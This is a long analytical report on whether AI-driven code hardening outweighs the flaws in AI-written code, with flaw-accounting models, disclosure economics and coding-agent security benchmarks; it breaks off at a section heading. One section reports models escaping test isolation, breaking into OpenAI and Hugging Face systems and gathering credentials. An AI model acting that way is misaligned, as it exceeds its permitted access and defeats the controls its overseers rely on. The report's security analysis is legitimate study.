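# Whether AI-driven code hardening outweighs the new attack surface created by AI-written code

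## What it would mean for hardening to outweigh the new risk

Most software contains security flaws. Until recently, human programmers both introduced and fixed them, but AI systems now do a good share of both. They search old code for flaws, write repairs, and translate programs into languages that rule out some kinds of mistake. This work, called code hardening, makes existing software harder to break into. AI systems also write large amounts of new code, which contains new flaws. Which effect is larger will determine whether the world's software base (all software in use, including its libraries, build tools and update channels) becomes easier or harder to attack. The answer also matters to people who study AI safety, because a future AI system with unintended goals might be among the attackers.

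### What a flaw is

A vulnerability, or flaw, lets someone make software do what its owners forbid. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public list of common programming weaknesses, gives a simple example in C, a language from the 1970s that is still used in much of the world's equipment. The program prompts the user for a last name, reserves memory for 20 characters, and copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. If someone types a 24-character name, the extra characters overwrite whatever the program was keeping in the neighbouring memory.

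Usually the program crashes. An input that causes such a crash is a proof of concept, because it shows that the flaw is real. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, which here would be an input that makes the program carry out an attacker's instructions. Turning a crash into an exploit can take a lot of work, because modern systems shuffle the layout of memory and confine programs to restricted areas. Many real flaws therefore never become usable. The repair, or patch, is small in this case, since the program only needs to copy no more characters than fit.

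It also matters who can reach the program. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or take data out. If the last-name program sits behind a public web form, the form is part of the attack surface. If the program runs on a computer with no network connection, almost nobody can reach the same bad code. New code can therefore add risk by containing flaws, by opening new points of entry, or both.

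### From the first draft to the last installed patch

Suppose the last-name code is part of a library that thousands of products include. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, describes what happens from discovery onwards and who acts at each step.

A person or a coding agent may have introduced the flaw when writing the copying step. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a code project and runs tools with little supervision. The flaw can remain in the code for years before a finder notices it. Some finders read code, and others run fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. An AI system can do either, but its report is only a candidate finding until somebody checks it.

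The finder, or someone acting for the finder, then reports the flaw to the vendor, the company or volunteers who maintain the library. If the flaw affects many vendors, a coordinator may step in. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against other waiting reports, and writes and tests a patch. Once the patch is in the original project, which is called an upstream fix, vendors of products that include the library still have to adopt it. The public learns of the flaw through an advisory, usually with a number from the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Finally, the deployer, whoever runs the software, such as a hospital, a bank or a phone's owner, has to install the patch. Until then, that copy is as vulnerable as before, and attackers can now read the advisory too.

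Organisations are slow at the last step, fixing known flaws. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) tracked flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, which organisations should fix first. They fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The sample covered more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws, up from 11. The backlog was already growing, but the data end in November 2025, before the big AI bug hunts of 2026, so they don't show how a surge of AI-found flaws would affect it.

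### Memory safety

The missing length check is one of many related mistakes. C gives programmers direct control over memory and, as NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) explains, relies on them to add the necessary checks. A language is memory-safe if it guarantees that a program cannot read or write memory it should not touch. C does not guarantee this, but ordinary Rust, a newer language for the same kinds of job, does. A Rust version of the last-name program would make room for the longer name or stop with an error, rather than overwrite neighbouring data.

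Microsoft attributed 70% of its vulnerabilities between 2006 and 2018 to memory-safety flaws. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share fell below 20% in 2025 on Android, where Google now writes much of its new low-level code in Rust. Google estimates about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of its Rust, against roughly 1,000 per million in its older C and C++. The Rust figure rests on one flaw in five million lines, caught before release, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But even if those lines contained another 49 flaws, the C and C++ rate would be about 100 times the Rust rate.

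Numbers like these explain the interest in having AI translate old C into Rust. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced a programme with this aim, TRACTOR, in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024). But Android's record comes from developers writing new code, and machine translation of decades-old programs may go differently. Rust also lets programmers mark sections of code as unsafe, where the compiler partly suspends its memory guarantees, and about 4% of Android's Rust is in such sections. Nor does memory safety prevent logic errors, such as a billing system showing every customer everyone else's bills.

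### When the attacker is an AI system

People seeking money commit most break-ins today. A misaligned system, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could break into computers for other reasons, even without malice or any ambition to run the world. Suppose training has left it with a strong tendency to get high scores on its tasks. Other machines may hold the answers, passwords or spare computing power, and a copy on a machine outside the developers' control would keep running after they switched off the original. Such access is useful for almost any goal, so we can expect some misaligned systems to seek it even without knowing what their goals will be.

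In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to models looking for answers to test tasks they could not solve. Some of them moved from their own tasks to gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. The models were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident is poor evidence about how released products behave. It is still relevant to hardening because the models got in partly by exploiting vulnerabilities, and a misaligned system that finds fewer usable ones can do less, whatever its goals.

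Time also matters, because code that people and AI systems write now may still be running when a much more capable system examines it.

### Two opposed claims

Optimists claim that AI will repair software faster than anyone adds flaws to it. Mozilla makes this case in *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a flaw the vendor has not yet had a chance to fix). It fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser after scanning the code with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic.

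The post argues, roughly, that automated tools used to find some flaws while expert humans found others that the tools missed. An attacker could win by putting months of expert effort into one flaw of the second kind, because an attacker needs a single gap and the defender has to close them all. A model that cheaply finds whatever an expert can find removes that advantage. The post also concludes that the "defects are finite," because people built Firefox in modules that people can reason about, and Mozilla had seen no AI-found bug that an elite human researcher could not have found.

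Defenders must also fix the flaws they find. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Schneier (2026) endorsed Mozilla's conclusion on the assumption that defenders can patch and can get the patches to users quickly. Firefox is a favourable case because it has a dedicated security team and a regular release schedule. Schneier's longer essay, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), covers less favourable cases. Schneier expects AI to give defenders the edge in new software once it writes secure code reliably, but is less sure that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a patch takes broader testing and a better understanding of the whole system. Much old software has no security team, and some of it cannot be patched.

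The opposite claim is that AI adds code faster than anyone can check it. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the computer scientist de Moura (2026) points to large companies that already attribute a quarter or more of their new code to AI, and objects that nobody is formally verifying it, which would mean proving mathematically that it meets its specification. That is true, but hardly anyone formally verified human code either. The worry is stronger for ordinary checks, such as a colleague reading a change before it goes in. In a 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, and only 48% said they always checked their AI-assisted code before committing it. The security firm SRLabs cites the survey but does not insist that the percentages are exact.

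AI-written repairs face the same shortage. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* quotes Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode, who wants teams to review an AI patch like any other code change before accepting it. He concedes that this may be impossible once agents produce far more code than people can read. The proposed alternative is automated review, preferably by a different tool from the one that wrote the code.

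The two sides are closer than they look, because both depend on machines to check the work of machines. If automated checking is good and keeps pace with new code, the volume of that code is much less worrying. If it isn't, new flaws will keep adding to the stock that Mozilla describes as finite. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that code could outgrow human understanding as AI writes more of it, and that bugs could then become complex faster than tools get better at finding them. Both claims could also be right about different software. Browsers and operating systems may get safer while small business tools that people generate with AI and never look at again do not.

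### Three yardsticks

All this leaves open what "outweigh" would mean. There are at least three things one could measure, and they can disagree.

The obvious measure is the number of exploitable flaws in software that people are running. Writing code adds to this number, and installing patches reduces it. Most published statistics are counts, but few are counts of exactly this. The CVE catalogue, for example, grows when people look harder for flaws, even if the software is improving. A count also gives a flaw in a little-used phone game the same weight as one in a hospital network.

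A second measure is what it costs an attacker to find a flaw and turn it into a working exploit. Mozilla says the industry's working goal for years was to make exploits too expensive for anyone without a practically unlimited budget. This cost can fall even as defenders remove flaws. In an invented example, a program has 200 flaws, all equally hard to find, and defenders remove 150 of them. An attacker now has to search about four times as long to find one. But if AI has meanwhile made searching ten times cheaper, finding a flaw costs 40% of what it did before, even though only a quarter of the flaws remain. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* expects AI to reduce the skill, money and time that an attack takes.

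Other factors push the cost back up. Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, and Schneier expects AI to clear out the obvious ones first, leaving subtle ones that take more computing to uncover. Layered defences also raise the cost. Firefox runs each website inside a sandbox meant to contain the damage, so attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that draws the page with another in the sandbox. Halving the number of flaws in each layer leaves only a quarter of the possible pairs.

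The third yardstick is whether anyone can compromise the systems that matter most, such as power grids, hospitals, the large cloud providers, and the clusters on which AI companies train their models. Averages across all software are a poor guide to the security of these systems, because industrial software tends to be old and one unpatched controller may be enough to let an intruder in. The intruder may not need a flaw in the code. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in, at 31% of breaches in Verizon's data, but phishing accounted for 16% and abused credentials for 13%. Which systems matter also depends on the attacker. A misaligned AI looking for spare computing power could use any poorly maintained machines, so the security of neglected, ordinary software would matter most. One trying to escape its developers' control or do serious damage would need to compromise a few particular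 systems.

The evidence bears on different yardsticks. Experiments on AI-written code and studies of real projects mostly count flaws. Public records of AI-found flaws also provide counts, but the repairs they list are often upstream fixes that users may not have installed. Translation into Rust also affects the count, for one family of flaws. Competitions such as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems found and patched flaws, come closer to measuring cost. The closest to direct evidence on the third yardstick is a test in which an AI system attacks a whole network, usually one that researchers built for the purpose.

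## Models of how the number of exploitable flaws rises and falls

The first of the three yardsticks, the number of exploitable flaws in running software, has an inflow and an outflow. For any one year:

flaws added = new lines of code × flaws per line

flaws removed = flaws found × share acted on × share fixed correctly × share installed

Maintainers act on a report when they accept that the flaw is real and write a fix. The last share is the fraction of running copies that receive the fix, so a patch that reaches 60% of copies counts as removing 0.6 of a flaw.

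In an invented example, the world adds 3 million lines of code in a year with 50 flaws per million lines, or 150 new flaws. Finders discover 400 flaws, maintainers act on 70% of them, half of the fixes work, and 60% of copies of the software get the working fixes. This removes 84 flaws, so the stock grows by 66, even though finders discovered more than twice as many flaws as the new code added.

| Invented case | Found | Acted on | Fixed correctly | Installed | Removed | Change in stock |
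|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 400 | 70% | 50% | 60% | 84 | +66 |
| Twice as many flaws found | 800 | 70% | 50% | 60% | 168 | −18 |
| Better fixing and installing | 400 | 70% | 90% | 90% | about 227 | −77 |

Raising the last two shares to 90% helps more here than doubling the number of findings. The shares multiply, so one low share limits the gain from improving anything else. A 50% rate of correct fixes is plausible, given CyberScoop's report that more than half of AI-written patches are broken.

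The number of findings can't stay at 400 for long, though, because finders have less to find as the stock shrinks. Suppose instead that the stock starts at 2,000 and finders find a fifth of it each year. The stock then moves towards the level at which removals match additions, which is about 3,570 flaws with the starting shares and about 1,320 with the better ones. It never reaches zero while people keep writing flawed code. Doubling the amount of new code doubles the level at which the stock settles.

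### Does removing a flaw help?

All this assumes that removing a flaw does some good. Rescorla doubted that in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper that became a journal article in 2005.

Imagine a researcher who is the first person anywhere to find a certain flaw. If the researcher discloses it, the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines whose owners haven't patched yet. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, perhaps nobody ever finds the flaw again and it costs nothing. Or an attacker finds it and exploits it in private for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until word gets out and the public round of break-ins follows anyway. If p is the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, disclosure lowers the expected cost only when

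p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private exploitation does a fifth as much damage as public exploitation, p has to exceed 83%. If it does four times as much, p only has to exceed 20%. Rescorla thought the private damage was probably small, because few attackers would know of the flaw and heavy use would reveal it. A critic in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mailing-list thread about the paper, objected that Rescorla had overlooked automated attacks, since a worm that spreads through an unknown flaw could do more harm than one that uses a published flaw. This objection is stronger now that AI agents can run attacks at scale.

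To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, so every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. In that case, p can't be larger than the share of all flaws that anyone will find during the software's life. If the supply of flaws is very large, that share is tiny, and fixing one flaw barely hinders attackers. If the supply is small, reports about a given release should decline as finders use up its flaws.

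Rescorla looked for this in records from ICAT, a database run by NIST, for four operating system releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He fitted lines and curves to the reports and found no statistically significant downward trend for any of the four. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group clearly declined. Pooling all 1,391 usable flaws gave a half-life of roughly three years, but this exaggerates depletion because recent programs had not been around long enough to contain old flaws.

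Even slow depletion did not make disclosure worthwhile in his model, because most people would rather suffer a break-in later than now. If future harm is discounted by 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only when a flaw that attackers discover does about 12% more harm than one that a researcher discloses. At 12% a year, the difference has to be about 52%.

The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title. Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of finding flaws, but he did not show that the rate was constant, and he called the data quite bad. He also limited the argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and allowed that research on automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. Faster automatic patching would also strengthen the case for disclosure by shrinking C_pub, which depends largely on the "share installed" from the accounting, since attackers can exploit systems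 that lack the patch. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects AI bug hunts to favour defence in the long run but to raise C_pub in the meantime, because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch.

Whelan (2004), replying on the Bugtraq mailing list, compared Rescorla's reasoning to that of someone in a leaking ship who sees that bailing has not lowered the water and decides to trim the sails instead. The analogy fairly describes the whole software base, where new code keeps adding flaws. It works less well against Rescorla's test, because a release that has already shipped gains no new flaws, so the number remaining should have fallen if finders were depleting them.

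### Fifteen releases of OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter ran a more careful version of the test and did see the level drop. They chose OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long put security first. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. Rescorla had dated flaws from the database's lists of affected versions, which can leave out older versions. Ozment and Schechter instead searched the code's history by hand to find when each flaw was introduced and when it was repaired.

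The study covered seven and a half years of the system's development, starting with version 2.3, from May 1998. Finders reported 140 flaws in that time, of which 87 (62%) were already in the starting version. At least 61% of the code in the last version also dated from the starting version. Reports of these old flaws fell significantly, from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that the expected rate of reports fell from one old flaw every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that about two thirds of the old flaws had been reported by the end of the study.

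So depletion can happen, but it was slow. Half of the old flaws that were discovered took more than 2.6 years to find, even though the project's developers were unusually keen to find them.

The same data raise doubts about estimating the number of new flaws from the amount of new code. The density of reported flaws in new code varied between releases from 0 to 33 per million lines, with an average of 6.6, and there was no significant correlation between the amount of new code and the number of new flaws. With only eight releases to compare, the study could easily have missed a correlation. Still, "flaws per line" is probably better suited to averages over large amounts of code than to any single release. The highest density was in version 2.4, which introduced encryption and key-exchange software. Such code may contain more flaws, or may just attract more people looking for them.

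The study's biggest weakness is that nobody recorded how many people were looking for flaws or how good they were. Reports would also halve if half the searchers lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of fixes in Mozilla's software and in Tomcat, a web server, changed in proportion to the number of people committing them. A falling count may therefore partly reflect a shrinking workforce.

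The improvement in OpenBSD seems to have lasted. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. If that holds elsewhere, old code improves because people keep searching it for flaws, and each batch of new code has to go through the same slow process.

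### Sparse or dense

Mozilla's developers hold that defects are finite, and in effect they disagree with Rescorla about how many flaws there are. Flaws are sparse if a program has few enough that finders could remove most of them, and dense if there is nearly always another to find.

Suppose an attacker has time to find five flaws in a program, and defenders have already fixed ten at random. If the program started with 20 flaws, the defenders have probably fixed about half of the five the attacker would have found. If it started with 20,000, the attacker can expect to still find practically all five, so the fixes gave almost no protection.

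*Dense* also has a strict mathematical meaning. Fractions are dense because there is always another one between any two of them. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses the theory of computation to discuss how flaws could meet that definition, and how this would affect the effort needed to find them. If flaws are dense in this sense, nobody can find and fix them all. Hardening could still increase the effort an attack takes, and that effort would then be a better measure than the number of flaws left.

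Researchers can estimate the total number of flaws, including undiscovered ones, from the overlap between two independent searches. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose a defender finds 50 flaws and an attacker independently finds 40, and ten are the same. The defender has found a quarter of the attacker's flaws, and so has probably found about a quarter of all flaws, which puts the total near 200. Fixing the defender's 50 flaws would also remove ten of the attacker's 40. If the overlap were only one flaw, the same 50 fixes would leave the attacker with 39.

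### How often two searchers find the same flaw

In the 2004 mailing-list thread, Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that experience suggested a strong correlation between the bugs one person finds and those others are likely to find. Rescorla (2004) answered that the question was open and needed more study. The best-known attempts to settle it came in 2017.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits gathered between 2002 and 2016. It measured how many of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. The typical share was 0.87% for a 90-day period and 5.76% for a one-year period, while the share for the full 14 years was 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after its flaw was discovered. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5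 years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used bug reports instead. They collected more than 2,600 flaws, almost all of high or critical severity, and found that 12.7% had reports from at least two different parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.4% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library with only 57 flaws in the sample. A first version of the paper put the overall rate at 15% to 20%, as The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The researchers lowered it after discovering that many of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's own automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Earlier estimates they cite include 4.6% for Chrome and just under 8% for Microsoft products.

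The methods err in different directions. Herr and colleagues could count a rediscovery only if it came before the public patch, because nobody gets credit for reporting a flaw after that, so they miss any later rediscoveries. But people who report bugs to the same company probably search in similar ways, so their finds may overlap more with each other's than with a spy agency's. Ablon and Bogart suspected that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different techniques. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the RAND figures measure how often secret flaws become public. Critics of government secrecy worry instead that a hostile agency will find the same flaw and tell nobody, and there are no data on how often that happens.

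At a rate of 5.76%, Rescorla's inequality implies that disclosure is worthwhile only if private exploitation does more than 16 times as much damage as public exploitation. The factor falls to about seven at 12.7%, 3.6 at Android's 21.9%, and 1.5 at 40%. The answer depends heavily on the time horizon. A flaw that nobody else is likely to find this year may still have a fair chance of being found within 14 years, which matters for code that will be in use that long.

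Ablon and Bogart say that a low overlap between the flaws different parties find could mean either that flaws are dense or that they are very hard to find. If flaws are dense, an attacker who loses one to hardening can easily find another. If they are hard to find, replacing one takes real effort, so a defender who can find them easily does attackers a lot of damage.

All of these figures describe human finders using tools from 2017 or earlier, so they should be treated as historical. Two people who run the same AI model on the same code may well find the same flaws far more often than those human finders did. Duplicate reports of AI-found flaws are now the natural place to check this.

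### When both sides search harder

AI raises the amount of searching on both sides at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked whom that favours. In their model a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N

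If an attacker and a defender each find two of a program's ten flaws, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws, because the two have probably found different ones. The number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds about half the flaws, after which it helps the defender. At low levels of effort this agrees with Rescorla, since fixing a few flaws out of many hardly hinders an attacker.

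If the attacker searches twice as hard as the defender, the number of usable flaws peaks higher, at five, but still falls to zero once the defender has found all ten. This is the best theoretical support for the optimists' view that defenders can win outright, provided that the number of flaws, N, is finite and the defender can find them all.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed for simplicity that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found until none are left. They report that the pattern also holds if discoveries overlap more than chance would predict, or if effort brings diminishing returns. More overlap favours the defender, and they thought automated tools might increase it. They judged the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but expected it to favour defence decisively in the long run if tools ever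 let defenders find a large majority of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

The model also counts a flaw as closed once the defender has found it, which the accounting at the start of this section gives reason to doubt. If only a share s of the defender's finds lead to working, installed fixes, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws becomes A × (N − sD) / N. With equal effort on both sides, this number eventually falls only if s is above one half. In the invented starting case, s is 70% × 50% × 60%, or 21%, so the number keeps rising as both sides search more. When each side has found all ten flaws, the attacker can still use about eight. In the better case, s is 57%. The number then starts to fall only after each side has found 88% of the flaws, and about four of the ten remain usable when each has found them all.

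This is somewhat too pessimistic, because the share of machines with a patch installed grows over time, and an attacker targeting one particular machine gains nothing when other people fail to install the patch. But it does mean that better AI bug finding alone can leave users worse off as long as fixing and installing lag behind.

### Unlike flaws and unequal searchers

The most doubtful assumption in these models is that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones. Two searchers each have a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw in a year, and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. Each searcher finds about 11 flaws, about five of which the other also finds. Capture-recapture, the method used to count fish, would then estimate a total of about 23 flaws, when there are 100.

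After a few years, reports about this program would dwindle, as they did for OpenBSD, and its developers might think it nearly clean. They would be right if attackers searched only as well as these two people. A better searcher, with a 50% chance of finding each hard flaw, would find about 40 that nobody had seen. The estimate that people had reported two thirds of OpenBSD's old flaws may likewise cover only the flaws that people could find in 2005. Rescorla also suggested that some flaws are obvious enough for people to rediscover, while the number of other flaws stays large and hardly falls.

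The fish method can also put the total far too high, because two searchers who look at different parts of a program will share few finds even when flaws are rare. This may explain some of RAND's low overlap.

Flaws also differ in what they let an attacker do. When Rescorla repeated the analysis with only severe flaws, they depleted slightly more slowly, so finders did not seem to be removing the worst flaws first. Many attacks also require several flaws in sequence. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that an attacker needs only one path into a system, but every step on that path has to work. Removing one flaw that many paths share can therefore do more good than removing dozens that are not part of any complete path.

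Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better tool as more search effort. This works if the tool only finds the same flaws faster, but not if it finds flaws that the other side cannot find at all. In that case the defender never finds all N flaws, however long the search goes on, and a later attacker who is more capable than today's defenders can exploit the ones they could not find.

Both attackers and defenders are gaining access to the tools. Provos, in *The Day After the Zero-Days*, describes using GLM 5.1, an AI model that anyone can download, to find flaws in a widely used library without human guidance, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of dollars per audit. Volunteers who maintain a small project can perhaps afford that, and so can criminals. The two groups differ more in what they can do with the results. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's approach to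 organisations that lag behind in defence, and warns that attackers who replace human labour with AI could launch far more attacks. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old software whose flaws defenders can find but can't reliably patch. Even a perfect search would remove very few flaws from such software.

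## Experiments on the security of code that AI writes

The accounting in the previous section depends on the number of flaws per new line of code. No experiment measures this directly for AI-written code. Instead, researchers give a model a programming task that has a safe and an unsafe solution, and count how often it produces the unsafe one. The tasks have grown from filling in a few missing lines to writing whole applications.

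### Copilot and the first user studies

Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They wrote 89 unfinished programs whose next lines could easily introduce one of the weaknesses MITRE lists as most dangerous. Copilot's suggestions turned these into 1,689 complete programs. The researchers checked them with an automated code analyser and by hand, and found that about 40% were vulnerable. They didn't have people complete the same programs without Copilot, so the figure doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

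Two user studies from 2022 compared code written with and without an AI assistant. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, such as encrypting a message. Those given an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model wrote significantly less secure code than the rest, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, some with a Codex assistant. The students with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others.

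The tasks may explain much of the difference. Several of Perry's tasks depended on specialist knowledge, such as which encryption method to choose, and someone who lacks that knowledge has little reason to question a suggestion. The shopping list mostly required careful memory handling, where students make many mistakes even without AI. Both studies were small, and in both a person decided which suggestions to keep. The studies are therefore weak evidence about today's coding agents, which often write the whole change themselves.

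### Veracode's fill-in-the-gap tests

The longest series of tests comes from Veracode, a company that sells security testing. Each task in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) is a single function with some lines missing and a comment describing what those lines should do. In one task, the comment asks for the database record that matches a user's ID. A model can safely pass the ID to the database as data, separate from the command. If it instead pastes the ID into the text of the command, an attacker could enter an "ID" that changes what the command does, a flaw called SQL injection.

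Veracode's test has 80 coding tasks, covering four kinds of security flaw in four programming languages. The prompts never mention security, and Veracode's own analysis tool checks the answers. In July 2025, more than 100 models chose the secure version 55% of the time on average. The average was about the same in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best at 68%. Larger models did hardly better than small ones, and models specialised in coding did no better than general ones. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, against 51% for the rest.

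The 56% is the average for the 11 recent models on the summer 2026 leaderboard, not for all of the 100 or more models Veracode has tested. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% in October 2025, so 68% is not a record, though the difference is about three answers on 80 tasks.

The pass rate also varied widely by type of flaw. Across all the models, it was 87% for choosing a sound cryptographic method and 83% for avoiding SQL injection. It was only 15% for cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that an attacker has slipped into its text, and 12% for log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's records. The overall figure is near one half largely because Veracode gave equal weight to two flaws that models usually avoid and two that they usually introduce. If three quarters of the tasks had tested for SQL injection and the rest for log injection, the same models would have scored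 about 65%.

Veracode has a plausible explanation for the split. The safe way to query a database works whatever the data, so a model can learn to use it every time. Avoiding the other two flaws requires knowing whether a piece of text came from a user, which a single function often doesn't show. This is at least partly a limitation of the test, though Veracode calls it an architectural limitation of the models. Veracode tested models without tools, whereas a coding agent can open other files to find out where the text came from. A person who saw only that one function would also have to guess or clean up every input.

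Veracode has a commercial interest in the result, and its press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), recommends several Veracode products. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the company makes its method public and states its limits, including that it did not test whether the code worked. But the tasks are designed to invite known flaws, so the result does not mean that 44% of all AI-written code is vulnerable.

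### Whole applications and features in real projects

Newer benchmarks run the finished program. In BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model writes the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. According to *MACGen* (2026), the benchmark has 392 tasks, covering 28 applications in each of 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for web software). Each application is tested to see whether it works and then attacked. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a small run in which the prompt didn't mention security. Of 28 applications, 26 worked, and 17 of those withstood every attack. A successful attack proves that an application has a flaw, but an application that withstands every attack may still have flaws that nobody tested for.

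The framework an agent builds on can greatly affect the security of its code. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents build the same web application in 12 sessions and ran 33 attack tests on the results. They concluded that the headline scores mostly reflected the framework. A framework with safe defaults leaves the agent fewer decisions to get wrong.

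*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that, like most professional programming, involves adding to existing software. The researchers searched the history of open-source Python projects for features that a human programmer had first written with a security flaw that someone later fixed. They went back to the version before the fix, deleted the feature, and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. The project's ordinary tests show whether the feature works, and tests for the old flaw, most of which came with the fix, show whether the agent has repeated it. The 186 tasks are much bigger than Veracode's, with reference solutions that average 175 lines in projects that average 236,000 lines.

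SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet was the best agent at producing working code. It completed 57% of the features, but only 11.8% of all the features were both working and secure, so about four in five of its working features had the old flaw. In one case it wrote a password check for Django, a popular web framework, that gave the right answers but varied in response time in a way that could let an outsider learn which usernames exist. Ordinary tests don't catch this kind of mistake, and neither do users trying the feature.

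Those were 2025 models. Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, has since tested newer ones on an extended version of the benchmark with 200 tasks. It excludes a few tasks from the scores because their security tests require details that nobody could be expected to guess. It also gives no credit when an agent looked up or remembered the published fix. The first two rows below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the others from two posts by Compagna (2026), *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

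| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but has the flaw | Secure share of working features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 47.5% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 42% |
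| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

The secure share of working features tripled between the first row and the September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which doesn't fit the idea that security has stalled. Veracode's flat average may better reflect how bare models write single functions than what agents can do in a project they can explore.

But the share of requests that end in working code with the old flaw has stayed near one half. Newer agents make fewer security mistakes per working feature, and they also complete many features that older agents would have left broken. Broken features add no flaws because nobody deploys them. The last column is the better guide if someone would otherwise have kept trying until the feature worked, and it shows a large improvement. If the feature would never have existed otherwise, the fourth column is better, and it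 shows almost no improvement.

Fixes that models remember could easily distort scores like these, because the projects and their repairs are public. Endor Labs excluded remembered fixes, which lowered Opus 5's score for working and secure code from 46.4% to 32.4% and left GPT-6 Astra's unchanged. The lower figures are the better guide to new code, because remembering a published fix doesn't help with a feature that nobody has written before.

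### What instructions and training change

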